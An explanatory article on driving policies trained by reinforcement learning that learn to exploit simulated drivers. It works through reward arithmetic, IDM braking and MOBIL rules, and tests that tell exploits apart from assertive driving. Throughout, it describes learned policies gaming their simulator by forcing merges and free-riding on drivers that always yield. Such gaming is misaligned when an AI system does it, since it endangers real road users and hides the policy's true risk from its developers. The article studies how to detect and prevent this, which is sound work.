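# Learned driving policies that exploit the simulated human drivers they train against

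## How a driving policy is trained among simulated drivers

A driving policy is a learned rule that maps what a car observes to steering and acceleration. Developers of self-driving cars often train such policies by trial and error in a simulator. The policy controls one car, the ego vehicle, while other programs, the simulated drivers, stand in for humans and control the cars around it. If the simulated drivers give way more reliably than people do, a policy that has practiced among them for millions of trials may come to depend on other cars giving way, and may then drive dangerously among people.

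*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019), for example, trains a policy to merge the ego vehicle into a full lane before its own lane ends. In the tests, 60 cars share the road, each 4 m long, with gaps of 0.5 to 3 m between them. No gap is large enough for the ego vehicle at the start, so another driver has to brake. The policy learned to probe into the target lane repeatedly until it found a spot. It merged in 80 to 90.5 percent of test runs, depending on how cooperative the other drivers were and whether traffic was stop-and-go.

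Each simulated driver in this benchmark has a cooperativeness setting, the probability that it slows for a car edging in from the side. Saxena and colleagues fixed the probability of slowing for a car directly in front at 1 for every driver, including the aggressive ones. So once the ego vehicle gets in front of another car, that car always tries to slow down. If every driver also braked for a car at its side, the policy would learn that turning the wheel makes a gap appear. It would have no reason to check whether the driver behind had noticed it or was slowing, because neither would ever have changed the outcome in training.

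A merging policy has to count on another driver letting it in. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, point out that a car that treats other cars as mere moving objects freezes in dense traffic, and that human drivers get through by relying on each other's cooperation. How much cooperation the policy counts on depends on the simulated drivers it trained with.

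### Reinforcement learning in traffic

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) uses a merging task simple enough to describe in full. A broken-down car blocks the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle must move into the next lane.

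The *state* is the situation at one instant, including the position, speed and heading of every car. The policy observes only part of it: the ego vehicle's motion, and the relative positions and speeds of up to eight cars within 30 m. It cannot observe how cooperative a driver is. Every half second the policy picks an *action*, which here combines a target speed (0, 3 or 5 m/s) with either staying in the lane or changing it. The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after each action: +1 for passing the broken-down car, −1 for a collision, +0.01 for being in the target lane, and −0.001 for each meter per second of deviation from the desired speed. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. It ends in success if the ego vehicle merges and stays in the new lane for 5 seconds, in a collision, or in a time-out if the vehicle has not left its first lane after 40 seconds.

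Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to raise the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 82 percent of an immediate one, so the policy earns more for a quick merge than for a slow one.

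The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that can happen once the policy has acted, and this is where the other drivers come in. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, has a transition function $T(s,a,s')$: the probability that state $s'$ follows when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. It covers the physics of the cars, and also whatever the other drivers do in the meantime. Write $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for the actions of the $n$ simulated drivers, and $\mu_i(b_i \mid s)$ for the rule by which driver $i$ picks its action. If they choose independently, then

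$$T(s,a,s') = \sum_{b_1,\dots,b_n} P(s' \mid s,a,b_1,\dots,b_n)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i(b_i \mid s)$$

where $P$ is the physics alone. A typical learning algorithm never receives this breakdown. It receives samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and in those samples a driver who brakes is no different from a tire that grips. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey, describe this as the assumption behind all single-agent methods: the other road users belong to the environment's dynamics, and their behavior is fixed, predefined or modeled separately. The policy therefore optimizes against its training partners, the simulated drivers it learns among, as if their habits were laws of nature.

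A rough calculation with the rewards above shows how much depends on those habits. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts into a gap that is too short, the driver behind yields with probability $p$, and the vehicles collide if that driver doesn't yield. Ignoring the discount and the small terms, the expected reward for cutting in is $p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$, while sitting still until the time-out earns about 0. Cutting in is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is above one half. A harsher penalty raises this threshold, to about 0.99 if the collision penalty is 100. But if $p$ is exactly 1, no penalty has any effect, because the collision never occurs in training.

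The simulated drivers of Bouton and colleagues have a parameter $c$ that works much like $p$. When a car enters a driver's yield area, the driver gives way with probability $c$. The researchers drew $c$ at random between 0 and 1. If they had set it to 1 throughout, so that drivers always gave way, the best policy would have been different, even with the same algorithm and reward.

### Why the training happens in simulation

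Training a driving policy by trial and error on public roads would cause real crashes. Even after training, the merging policies of Bouton and colleagues collided in more than 2 percent of runs, and an untrained policy collides far more often. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) write in *Waymax* that cost and risk make simulation a crucial tool for developing self-driving software.

Policies that learn by playing against copies of themselves need billions of steps of experience to reach human level, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). One real car making ten decisions a second, nonstop, would take more than three years to collect a billion steps. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) reports a simulator that runs 10.5 million agent steps a second on eight graphics processors, or a billion in about a minute and a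 half. An agent step is one car moving forward by one time step. The simulator that Rowe and colleagues built runs 50,000 steps a second on one processor while also drawing a simple camera view for each car.

Four examples give a fair idea of the many simulators researchers use. Waymax, from Waymo and Google DeepMind, starts each scene from a real recording in Waymo's public motion dataset and runs on graphics processors or similar chips. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities with a simulator and a scoring scheme. highway-env, released by Edouard Leurent in 2018, is a small open-source set of invented road scenes such as highways and merges. SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator that moves each vehicle individually through whole road networks.

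### Open-loop and closed-loop simulation

In an open-loop simulation, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the policy outputs, and the software only compares that output with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop simulation, the policy controls the ego vehicle, so its actions affect what it observes next. Trial-and-error learning needs a closed loop because the policy's actions in an open loop don't change what happens.

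In a closed-loop test, the other drivers may or may not react to the ego vehicle. Karnchanachari and colleagues run nuPlan's closed-loop tests in two modes, with the other cars either replaying their recordings or responding to the ego vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) instead uses "open-loop" for any replay of recorded data. The nuPlan usage is more exact because it separates whether the ego vehicle's actions affect the simulation from whether the other drivers respond to them.

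### Four kinds of simulated driver

The simplest way to simulate other drivers is log playback, in which their cars repeat trajectories recorded from real cars, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. Their motion is entirely human, and it makes sense as long as the ego vehicle does roughly what the recorded car did. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier, the car behind may run into it, and the simulator counts a collision that an attentive human would have avoided. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that a closed-loop simulation diverges quickly from the log once the policy acts differently. A policy trained on playback cannot learn to force other drivers to yield, because they never react to it. It also cannot learn to negotiate a merge, because the only gaps it gets are those the recorded drivers left.

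Rule-based drivers respond to the ego vehicle. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. Researchers often pair it with MOBIL, a rule that decides when a car changes lane by weighing its own gain against the braking it causes others. In nuPlan the IDM cars follow the center line of their lane, and in Waymax they follow their recorded path at whatever speed the formula gives. These cars can slow, stop and speed up for the ego vehicle, but they cannot swerve around it. Even in its reactive mode, nuPlan replays pedestrians and cyclists from the log, because Karnchanachari and colleagues found their behavior often uncooperative and hard to model. Reactive cars reduce the number of false collisions and let a scene run for longer. However, Fu and colleagues observe that an IDM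 car stops to avoid hitting the ego vehicle, so a policy in training has less incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself. Rahmani and colleagues add that IDM and MOBIL capture aggregate traffic but do not easily reproduce how much individual drivers vary.

A driver model can also be trained on recorded driving. In the most common method, behavior cloning, a neural network trains on pairs of situations and human actions until its actions come close to the human ones. The resulting driver can in principle respond as the people in the data did, by easing off, closing the gap or changing lanes. It is reliable only in situations similar to those in the data. Small errors lead it into situations that no recorded driver encountered, where its errors grow. Ordinary traffic data probably contain few examples of a car forcing its way in at close range. Rahmani and colleagues warn that models of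 this kind may match the statistics of logged driving and still fail to respond plausibly when another car does something new, which they call the core requirement for closed-loop simulation.

In self-play, copies of the policy control the other cars, so there is no separate driver model. These copies can do whatever the ego vehicle can do, including yield, block, swerve or push in. Their behavior changes during training, so the rules $\mu_i$ in the transition function are no longer fixed. Rowe and colleagues see this as the method's strength, because the policy keeps encountering dangerous interactions that are rare in human driving logs. In their setup, each copy that trains by reinforcement learning also gets its own random weighting of the rewards, which produces both cautious and aggressive drivers from a single policy. However, nothing in plain self-play ties the copies to human habits.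 They yield when yielding has increased their reward, whereas a human driver in the same situation may have other reasons or may not be looking.

### How common the method is

Training a driving policy still starts with imitation. As of June 2026, Rowe and colleagues call behavior cloning of human driving logs the dominant way to train models that turn camera images into a planned path. NVIDIA describes the newest driving models, which combine vision, language and action, as mostly trained in open loop. It presents reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation as a second stage that improves a policy already trained on recordings.

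Research on policies that learn to drive mainly in simulation has picked up since 2025, when a team at Apple published GIGAFLOW, a policy trained by self-play on synthetic data alone. According to Charraut and colleagues, it achieved the best results so far on the standard planning benchmarks among policies that had never trained on them. Some industry teams have since reproduced it, and Valeo, a car-parts maker, has worked with the institute KE:SAI and New York University on an open-source version called OpenGigaflow. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turns real driving logs into interactive scenes with a mix of agents, trains a policy in them by reinforcement learning, and then trains a camera-only system to copy that policy. With some extra search at test time, the policy averages 93.57 on nuPlan across the replay and reactive modes and outscores a replay of the human drivers' own trajectories.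 The other cars in nuPlan are either recordings or IDM drivers, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform among other kinds of drivers.

Companies give less detail. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) lists reinforcement learning among its training methods, with feedback from a second AI system, the Critic, that flags poor driving. In 2026 Waymo called closed-loop simulation essential for such learning and wrote that the surrounding traffic "will react naturally", but gave no figure for how closely those reactions match human ones. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that Baidu trains its robotaxis with a system that can generate up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, but does not specify whether the training is by reinforcement or by imitation.

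Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) cites Waabi's realism score of 99.7 percent for its simulator. The score comes from Waabi's own paired tests and reflects how closely its robotaxi's driving on the road matches its driving in the simulator. Other companies do not share similar measurements. A high score does not necessarily mean that the simulated human drivers give way as often as real ones do.

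## What makes a maneuver an exploit and not merely assertive driving

An exploit is learned behavior whose success depends on a response that the simulated driver gives but real drivers do not reliably give. One way to test a maneuver that works in the simulator is to hold it fixed and replace the simulated driver's response with the one a person would give in the same situation. The maneuver is assertive driving if it still works and an exploit if it now leads to crashes or near misses.

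This test holds the policy fixed but lets the ego vehicle's path change. Suppose the ego vehicle edges toward the next lane and the driver there keeps her speed. The policy passes if it steers back, even though it did not get into the lane, and fails if it keeps steering toward her.

Real drivers don't yield every time, so the test also needs a standard for "reliably". The reward used in training supplies one.

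### The break-even yield probability

Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, trains a policy on a simulated merge with a reward of +100 for success and −500 for a collision. Repeat the earlier calculation with these numbers: if the driver behind yields with probability $p$ and waiting earns 0, forcing pays whenever

$$100p - 500(1-p) = 600p - 500 > 0$$

that is, whenever $p$ is above 0.833. Among simulated drivers who always yield, each forced merge earns 100. If real drivers yield in 80 percent of cases (a number picked for illustration), the same maneuver loses 20 points per attempt on average.

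Waiting is usually worth something, because a gap may open a few seconds later. With a reward $R$ for merging, a collision penalty $C$ and a value $W$ for waiting, the break-even yield probability is

$$p^{*} = \frac{C + W}{C + R}$$

If waiting is worth 90, $p^{*}$ rises to 590/600, or 0.983. Forcing is an exploit when the simulated driver's probability of yielding is above $p^{*}$ and a real driver's is below it.

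A forced merge is therefore not an exploit just because the simulated driver yields more often than people do. If the simulated driver yielded with probability 0.99 and people with probability 0.95, and waiting earned nothing, forcing the merge would have a higher expected reward than waiting with either driver. The ego vehicle would crash in one of every twenty attempts on real roads, which nobody would accept, but the fault would lie in the reward. A threshold of 0.833 puts the break-even point at one crash in six merges. Moving it to one crash in 10,000 would require a collision penalty of about a million. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends checking a reward in this way, by finding the point at which a risky option and a safe one have equal expected reward, then comparing the implied tolerance for risk with one derived from people.

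The calculation assumes that the ego vehicle commits before it knows whether the other driver will yield. A policy can instead edge over and commit only if the driver behind has begun to slow. Suppose it meets 100 drivers, of whom 80 slow down to yield and one of the other 20 slows for an unrelated reason and then speeds up again. The ego vehicle merges 80 times and crashes once, for an average of +75 per attempt, compared with −20 for a policy that commits blindly. Both policies rely on other drivers yielding, but the blind policy's average would be positive only if drivers yielded more often than these do.

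### Forcing and free-riding

A forcing maneuver ends in a collision or near miss unless the other driver gives way. Cutting into a gap that is too short is the standard case, and turning left across oncoming traffic is another. In free-riding, the policy never learned to avoid collisions itself because the simulated drivers avoided them. Fu and colleagues described the incentive for this in Waymax, where an IDM car stops rather than hit the ego vehicle.

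Free-riding and forcing into gaps can occur separately. A free-riding policy may never cut in on anyone but still hit a car that drifts into its lane, because every drifting car in training corrected itself. A policy that forces its way into gaps may still be excellent at braking for hazards ahead.

Forcing and free-riding also call for different tests. To find forcing, a tester replaces the driver who yields with one who keeps going, and counts collisions. To find free-riding, the tester has another car create the danger and checks whether the ego vehicle responds. A larger collision penalty discourages forcing if simulated drivers sometimes refuse to yield. It does little to discourage free-riding if the simulated drivers prevent every collision that the ego vehicle could have prevented, because the policy is then never penalized for failing to act.

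The ego vehicle can't free-ride when the car in front stops suddenly, because only the ego vehicle can respond. Tang identifies such stops as the most common cause of the collisions that remained after training, and shows the policy responding to one by braking hard and steering to one side. Free-riding is more likely when another car approaches from behind or from the side, because the other driver can then resolve the conflict alone.

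### Problems that resemble exploits

A policy can also drive badly because its designers wrote the wrong reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded rules of thumb for good driving in addition to good outcomes. One reward penalized every lane change, which would discourage the ego vehicle from moving away from an erratic driver. A policy with this flaw misbehaves and earns a high return among both real and simulated drivers, whereas an exploit earns its high return only in the simulator. Correcting the reward may therefore not remove an exploit, and making the simulated drivers more realistic won't fix a bad reward.

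Overfitting to a particular road is a separate problem. Tang's simulator contains a single merge, which he traced from a satellite image, so a policy trained there might depend on the shape of that road. Testing it on another road with the same simulated drivers would reveal this. Changing the drivers instead of the road would reveal a dependence on its training partners, which Tang also calls overfitting. Not every such dependence is an exploit. A policy trained among cars that never yield does not rely on other drivers to yield, but it may still fail with new drivers by waiting indefinitely at a junction where a person would have let it go.

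Some assertive maneuvers would work on real people and still be unwelcome. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) simulates a "selfish" car that considers only its own safety, speed and comfort. In one scenario it merges into a small gap and makes the human driver brake, and in another it turns left at once and forces an oncoming driver to slow down. If real drivers would brake too, the car is rude but isn't exploiting the simulated driver. The simulation can't show whether they would, because its human driver always computes the best response to the car's plan, and the car knows the cost function that this driver minimizes. If a real driver was looking at the radio and didn't brake, the same merge would be an exploit.

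### Model exploitation and objective mismatch

The same problem has a longer history in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program first learns a model that predicts the consequences of its actions and then picks the actions that do best according to the model. Write $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ would earn in the real world, and $\varepsilon(\pi)$ for the error in the model's estimate of it:

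$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest $J_{\text{sim}}$. A policy can raise its score by driving well, which increases the first term, or by reaching situations where the model overestimates the return, which increases the second. The latter is usually called model exploitation. Exploiting a simulated driver is a special case in which the error is in the rule for the other cars' behavior, not in the physics.

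One might hope that a driver model is safe to train against if it predicts human driving accurately. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for doubt. The program in their setting solves two separate optimization problems:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

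On the left, it adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as likely as possible. On the right, it uses the finished model to choose actions that earn reward. The left side doesn't include the reward, so it doesn't favor accuracy in the situations that matter most for the task. They call this gap between what the model is trained for and what it is used for objective mismatch.

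Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. They found no clear relation between a model's accuracy on data covering the full range of situations and the reward a controller earned using it. With one of the cart models, the controller earned a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to that model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the model's accuracy on held-out data improved slightly.

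The experiment was a deliberate search for a bad model, and its cart-and-pole task involves no other drivers. It shows that an accurate model can be a poor one to act on, but not how often this happens. The same problem could plausibly arise in driving. A driver model might predict thousands of hours of ordinary traffic well but be wrong about what happens when a car cuts in two meters ahead. Such moments hardly affect average accuracy, but a policy that benefits from the error will create them repeatedly. According to *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, the error may persist even with infinite data if the model is too simple or has the wrong form. The survey also cites work in which further gains in model accuracy contributed less and less to performance, so the relation between the two remains unsettled.

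### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting exploits rests on four premises:

1. The simulated driver yields more often than people do in the same situation.
2. The ego vehicle gains from the yield.
3. The reward contains no charge for the braking that the maneuver causes.
4. The training search finds the behavior.

Any of the four conditions can be false, but if all of them hold, and simulated drivers yield often enough to make forcing in worthwhile while real drivers do not, training will produce a policy that forces its way in and fails with people.

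Whether simulated drivers yield too often depends on the simulator. In log playback, which *DriveMLP* (2026) uses for training, the other cars do not react to the policy, so it has no yielding to exploit. The recordings may still contain some courtesy, since a car whose driver slowed to let the recorded car in will slow at the same point in the replay, whatever the ego vehicle does. A rule-based driver may also yield too little. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a junction where an IDM car coming from the right always takes the right of way, because it does not perceive the ego vehicle as a car to interact with. The IDM cars in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also ignore the ego vehicle, and can hit it, unless the simulator makes them cooperative. The probability that a car is cooperative is set between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2. A cooperative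 car sets its desired speed to zero when the ego vehicle gets close to the conflict zone. At the lowest settings, a policy would learn to be cautious, perhaps too cautious. The merging simulator of Bouton and colleagues, which sets yielding at random, also includes many drivers who yield less than 83 percent of the time.

How much the ego vehicle gains when another driver yields depends on the traffic. On a quiet highway, a car that waits will merge a few seconds later. With the numbers from Tang's simulator, forcing a merge is never better than waiting once waiting is worth 100, even if the other driver always gives way. In a full lane with a dead end ahead, waiting is worth close to nothing. A policy trained against the same simulated drivers could therefore learn to force its way in at rush hour but not at night.

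The premise about braking is the one that a designer can change most directly. Suppose the reward includes a charge $k$ each time another driver has to brake for the ego vehicle. With waiting worth 0, forcing pays when

$$(100-k)\,p - 500(1-p) = (600-k)\,p - 500 > 0$$

A penalty of 50 for making the other car yield raises the break-even yield probability from 0.833 to 0.909. With a penalty of 100 or more, forcing is never worthwhile, even at $p = 1$. A collision penalty has no effect at $p = 1$ because the other car always yields, whereas this penalty applies to every yield. Tang's reward includes small penalties for using the turn signal, leaving the center of the lane and steering abruptly, but none for making others brake. In *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024), by contrast, the goal of the merging task is to reach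 a position midway between the cars ahead and behind without making the car behind brake sharply.

A charge for other people's trouble needs a baseline. Sun and colleagues define their courtesy term as

$$C_{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

where $C_H$ is the human driver's cost given what the car does, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the human could have had in some alternative world. They try three such worlds: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one scenario the human wants to turn right while the car approaches from the left. If the baseline is a car that carries on, the courteous car goes first, since the human would have had to slow down anyway. With either of the other two baselines it lets the human go first.

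Errors in the simulated driver's behavior distort even a well-chosen penalty. If that driver slows gently where a person would have to brake hard, the policy is penalized too little for the maneuver.

Tang starts training with a collision penalty of 100 and raises it to 500 over the first 1,000 updates. This puts the break-even yield probability at 0.5 early on, while the policy is exploring. The heavier penalty can later undo a habit of forcing, but only if some simulated drivers refuse to yield. Tang expects that a policy trained among IDM cars that always yield would become "ultra aggressive", though he doesn't present this as a measured result.

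Training can also miss a high-reward behavior. Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to control a car's acceleration on a highway ramp. After about 7 million practice merges, the network braked fully regardless of the situation, so they used a version saved at 4.3 million instead. If training can lose good behavior it has already found, it can also miss an exploit. This is not a reliable safeguard, because a longer or better search may find the exploit.

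### A hard case: probing a full lane

The dense-traffic policy of Saxena and colleagues probes repeatedly, which may be negotiation, like a person edging into a queue and watching who lets them in, or may be exploitation of simulated drivers that are programmed to give up.

While the ego vehicle is within a simulated driver's view to the side, that driver decides anew every 0.2 seconds whether to slow down. Even an uncooperative driver who slows with a probability of only 0.1 each time therefore has a 65 percent chance of slowing at least once within two seconds. One slow step opens little room, but a policy that keeps probing gives the driver many chances to slow. A person who has decided to close the gap presumably doesn't reconsider at random five times a second, so persistence probably works better in this simulator than on a road.

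When the car then enters the lane, every simulated driver tries to slow down. Most real drivers would try too, but they would have to notice the car first. A driver who takes one second to react at 3 m/s travels 3 m in that time, which is the largest gap between cars at the start of these tests. The published reward formula has no term for other cars' braking and lists no separate penalty for a collision.

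Some of the results suggest that the policy is merely assertive. In stop-and-go traffic, it succeeded in 85.5 percent of runs among cooperative drivers and in 80 percent among aggressive ones. The success rate of a planner that predicts how nearby cars will move and plans around them fell from 99 to 81 percent, even though it only had to enter the lane, while the learned policy also had to stay there for five seconds. The learned policy thus seems to depend less than the planner on drivers who yield to a car at their side. But these tests never varied how drivers respond to a car directly in front of them, and the entry depends on that response.

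The average closest distance to another car in the successful runs was 0.30 to 0.38 m. Simpler planners in the same tests came about as close, so the traffic itself partly explains the small gaps. Saxena and colleagues count collisions, time-outs, leaving the road and reaching the dead end together as failures, so it is unknown how often a probe ended in a crash. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee collision-free driving, and suggest a separate overseer that checks each action before the car carries it out.

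The probing looks more like negotiation, though it is made easier by simulated drivers that change their decisions too readily. The entry could be an exploit or merely assertive driving. A tester could find out by making the driver behind fail to brake in a small share of runs and counting the collisions in those runs separately.

### Whether any car can merge without relying on others

If a car can enter a full lane only when someone yields, every merging policy relies on other drivers, and "exploit" might seem to apply to all of them. Schester and Ortiz cite a result that appears to support this objection: no controller can guarantee that cars won't collide when they act independently and without coordinating.

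The result comes from a small game in Schester's 2023 dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge*. Two cars, one on the ramp and one on the highway, approach the point where their lanes join. On each turn, both cars must move at the same time, each going forward one, two or three blocks. They collide if they land on the same shared block. If both are one block before the merge and choose at random, three of the nine combinations end in a collision. If one car is a block further back, two of the nine do. If the cars take turns, the second can always pick a free block.

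In the game, when two cars are close and neither knows the other's action, they cannot rule out a collision. Schester's conclusion that a collision is "unavoidable" is too strong, because a car that is a block behind can avoid any collision on that turn by moving a single block.

A second version of the game shows why the risk remains. Each driver either keeps speed or changes speed to give way. A driver who keeps speed gets 1 if the other gives way and 0 if neither does, because they collide. Giving way is worth $a$ to the first driver and $b$ to the second, both between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random, the first keeps speed with probability $1-b$ and the second with probability $1-a$, so they collide with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. This probability is small when giving way is nearly as good as going first, but it is never zero. The game also has two equilibria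 without collisions, in which one particular driver always gives way. To reach one of these, the drivers need a way to settle who goes first, such as a right-of-way rule. Real roads have such rules, and drivers can also watch each other's speed and brake lights.

The dissertation puts the risk in a numerical version of the game at about one in ten million and derives nearly the same figure from US crash statistics. The match means little because the second figure is the average distance between crashes divided by all the miles driven in the country, which does not measure the risk of a merge.

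With enough room, a merging car doesn't need other drivers to yield. Schester and Ortiz calculated when two cars would collide even if both acted ideally, and found such cases only on ramps of 40 m or less, with the cars starting nearly level with each other. In their tests with one merging car and two highway cars, the learned controller had no collisions on ramps of 60 m or more, even when the traffic held its speed or accelerated and braked at random. When they added more cars, it had some collisions on longer ramps.

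The ego vehicle has no room in the full lane of Saxena and colleagues, so it has to rely on another driver to yield, as the objection says. The definition of an exploit allows such reliance. Whether a maneuver is an exploit depends on whether people yield often enough by the time the ego vehicle can no longer back out. This test does not apply on a 20 m ramp with the two cars level at highway speed. They collide whatever the other driver does, so a crash there is not evidence of an exploit.

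## Why car-following and lane-change models give way

In many simulators, the car behind a forced merge follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). An IDM car immediately brakes for whatever is directly ahead in its lane, however it got there. It can therefore avoid crashes that a driver with an ordinary reaction time could not, and a policy trained among such cars can learn to rely on this braking.

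### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the IDM to reproduce traffic jams observed on freeways. They wanted a simple model whose parameters have an intuitive meaning. In its usual form, it sets a car's acceleration to

$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

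Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap from its front bumper to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, meaning how much faster it is going than the car ahead. The other symbols are settings:

- $v_0$ is the desired speed, and $a$ is the maximum acceleration.
- The exponent $\delta$, usually 4, sets how the acceleration tapers off as the car nears its desired speed.
- $s_0$ is the minimum gap, which the car keeps even in standing traffic.
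- $T$ is the time headway, so $vT$ is the distance the car covers in that time.
- $b$ is the comfortable braking rate.

The quantity $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants at that moment. It grows with speed, and grows further when the car is closing in on the one ahead. If the actual gap equals $s^*$, the braking term is as large as the maximum acceleration. At half that gap it is four times as large. The term grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so $b$ doesn't cap the braking, despite its name.

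The strong response to short gaps is deliberate. A car approaching a standing obstacle would stop just in time if it braked constantly at $b_k = v^2/(2s)$. At high closing speeds, where the other terms in $s^*$ matter little, the model's deceleration is about $b_k^2/b$. With $b = 2$ m/s², a car that needs to brake at 1 m/s² starts at only 0.5 m/s², but one that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s². Treiber and colleagues describe this as drivers overreacting in an emergency to regain control of the situation, and say it makes the model collision-free.

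The formula has no reaction delay either, since the acceleration at each instant depends on the speed, gap and closing speed at that same instant. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, note that IDM cars are therefore safe even with a time headway of zero.

They also point out that the model was built for a single lane, where the gap to the car ahead changes smoothly. When another car cuts in, it immediately becomes the leader, and $s$ and $\Delta v$ jump. The equation doesn't account for whether the car had the right to cut in or whether the driver behind has noticed it.

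### A cut-in worked through

Suppose an IDM car is driving at 20 m/s when the ego vehicle enters its lane at 10 m/s, leaving a gap of 15 m. The IDM car has a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s², comfortable braking of 2 m/s², a headway of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a desired speed of 30 m/s and an exponent of 4. The gap it wants is

$$s^* = 2 + 20\cdot 1.5 + \frac{20\cdot 10}{2\sqrt{1.5\cdot 2}} \approx 89.7\ \text{m}$$

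and its acceleration is

$$\dot v = 1.5\left[1-\left(\frac{20}{30}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{89.7}{15}\right)^{2}\right] \approx -52\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This is more than five times the acceleration of gravity, and no ordinary car can brake that hard. Kesting and colleagues take 8 m/s² as the physical maximum. If the IDM car brakes at that limit and the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap shrinks by $10^2/(2\cdot 8) = 6.25$ m while the IDM car loses the 10 m/s difference. It ends up 8.75 m behind the ego vehicle, without a crash.

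If the driver behind takes one second to react (an assumed value, since real reaction times vary), the car closes 10 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 5 m. It would then have to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a crash. At 8 m/s², it hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s.

For a delay $\tau$ and maximum braking $B$, the smallest gap that avoids a crash is

$$s_{\min} = \Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2B}$$

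At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the following driver needs a gap of 6.25 m to avoid a collision when braking immediately, and 16.25 m when braking after a one-second delay. Any cut-in that leaves a gap between those two distances succeeds in the simulator, where drivers react without delay, but causes a crash with a driver who brakes just as hard one second later. The exploit would remain even if the simulator matched human braking strength exactly.

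Such an IDM car never yields when the gap is below the threshold and always yields when it is above. A reward that penalizes only collisions gives the policy no reason to leave more than 6.25 m.

### What MOBIL restricts

MOBIL, the lane-change rule often paired with the IDM, is short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". *FORESEE* (2026), a proposal for a cooperative alternative, still calls it widely adopted and uses it as the baseline. MOBIL uses the IDM, or another car-following model, to calculate how each affected car would accelerate before and after the change. Farama's *Behavior*, the page that documents the simulated drivers in highway-env, gives its two conditions. The safety condition is

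$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

and the incentive condition is

$$g_c + p\,(g_n + g_o) \ge \Delta a_{\text{th}}, \qquad g_i = \tilde a_i - a_i$$

The subscript $c$ marks the car that wants to change lane, $n$ the car that would follow it after the change, and $o$ the car following it now. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change, so $g_i$ is how much acceleration car $i$ gains or loses. The safety condition rules out a change that would make the new follower brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$. The incentive condition requires a gain of at least $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$, where the politeness factor $p$, between 0 and 1, weights the other two drivers' gains and losses. According to *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010), the incentive condition also protects the car changing lane, because moving in too close behind a slow car would force it to brake hard and bring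 it no gain.

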